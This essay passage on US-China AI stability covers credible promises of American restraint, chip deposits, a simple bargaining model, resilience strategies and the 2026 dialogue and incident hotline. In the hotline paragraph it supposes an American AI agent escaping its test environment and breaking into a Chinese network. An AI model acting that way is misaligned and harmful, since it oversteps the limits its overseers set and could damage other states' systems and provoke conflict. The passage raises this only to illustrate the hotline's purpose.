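*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could make a believable promise never to use AI to threaten another state's survival, even if it became strong enough to do so easily. Patell and Guest, who wrote the paper, think this promise would be in the United States' own interest, since it would suffer badly in a preventive war even if it won.

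China might doubt the American promise for two reasons. A penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be too small to restrain it after AI has made it far richer and stronger. American intentions could also change, since a new president might want different things, and so might the same president once domination became possible.

Most of the usual ways to show good faith would not convince a rival. Washington would damage its reputation by breaking a public promise, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and other states might no longer be able to punish the United States. Spending money on reassurance doesn't help much either, because an aggressive government would gladly spend as much as a peaceful one, since it would gain even more from avoiding an attack while it was still vulnerable.

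Patell and Guest find deposits more promising, because the United States would lose them only if it broke its word. It could place many AI chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and a state that could overpower China might also be able to take its chips back.

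The United States could take milder steps sooner. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and a bigger say in decisions to use force. Each step would make it slightly harder or more embarrassing to break a promise. Patell and Guest think several together might be enough, though they don't expect any single one to be.

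A promise that B doubts may still help keep the peace if the danger is uncertain. Suppose A and B are equally strong, the disputed goods are worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 in a war. B can expect 0.4 from attacking now. A promises to leave B with half the goods, but a breakthrough would raise A's chance of victory to 0.9, and B could then keep at most 0.2 if A broke its word. If B is sure the breakthrough will happen, it should wait only if it thinks A is at least two-thirds likely to keep the promise. If B thinks the breakthrough is only 50% likely, a one-third chance is enough.

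Hendrycks is more pessimistic. In a reply to critics of MAIM, quoted by Patell and Guest, he and Adam Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". This seems too strong, because in the example B needs only moderate trust. But even a trusted promise would cover only a state's survival, while Fearon's declining state may go to war over the terms it will have to accept later. The United States could keep its promise and still use its new strength to get its way over trade or the South China Sea.

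### Riding out the transition

The last proposal requires no agreement with a rival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus less on winning the AI race and more on avoiding disaster along the way, however fast AI advances. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give its rivals. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

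Mazarr recommends a similar approach, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". He would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence about each other's progress, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others, so that no single moment gives one state total dominance. If it arrives suddenly instead, his plan will have much less time to work.

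Resilience makes a strike on data centres less useful, and it also makes a rival's breakthrough less frightening. In the example, B's defences might hold A's chance of victory after the breakthrough to 0.65 instead of 0.9. The shift in power would then be 0.15, which is less than the two sides' combined losses from war, so B would have no reason to attack. China's resilience matters as much as America's in removing this motive for attack, but the US government has no plans to pay for China's.

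Mueller's earlier chapter in the RAND collection contains some of the best criticism of this approach. A government must pay for protection in advance, and some protective measures would slow AI development. A partial defence may be worth little, because an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and they may refuse the extra cost.

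Mueller also warns that a state cannot both protect itself as fully as possible and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable. If the United States made its data centres impossible to sabotage, China would lose a way to stop a project it feared, and MAIM's supporters want China to keep that option. It is also impossible to prepare a specific defence against a weapon that AI has not yet invented.

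Even so, resilience is probably the easiest of these proposals to start, because a government can begin alone and benefits even if its rival does nothing. Backups and better cybersecurity also help against criminals and accidents. RAND has argued in another paper that if damaging AI incidents become common, the countries best at handling them could gain an advantage.

### What governments have done so far

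By late 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to limit it. Before President Xi's summit at the White House in September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*).

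Both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls it the "AI" dialogue. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the difference matters less than it might seem. China also said in its account of the summit that AI must stay under human control.

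The next exchange was due in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's plans for it shortly before the two presidents were to meet again in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government with that aim is unlikely to accept caps meant to keep China level with the United States.

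Lonergan describes these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They include no way to verify or enforce compliance, and they don't change the balance of AI power. They are useful mainly for preventing accidents from turning into wars. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, had a similar purpose. If an American AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese network, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

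A hotline call would be less convincing if the two countries were also secretly sabotaging each other's AI, as they would under MAIM, because a saboteur would give the same explanation as an innocent country. A hotline also gives a country no reason to feel safer if it fears that its rival will soon be much stronger.

Governments have also obtained promises from AI companies. At a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), agreed to publish plans for managing the most serious risks from their models. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits each company would set for itself. These commitments are voluntary and do not cover how either country's armed forces use AI.
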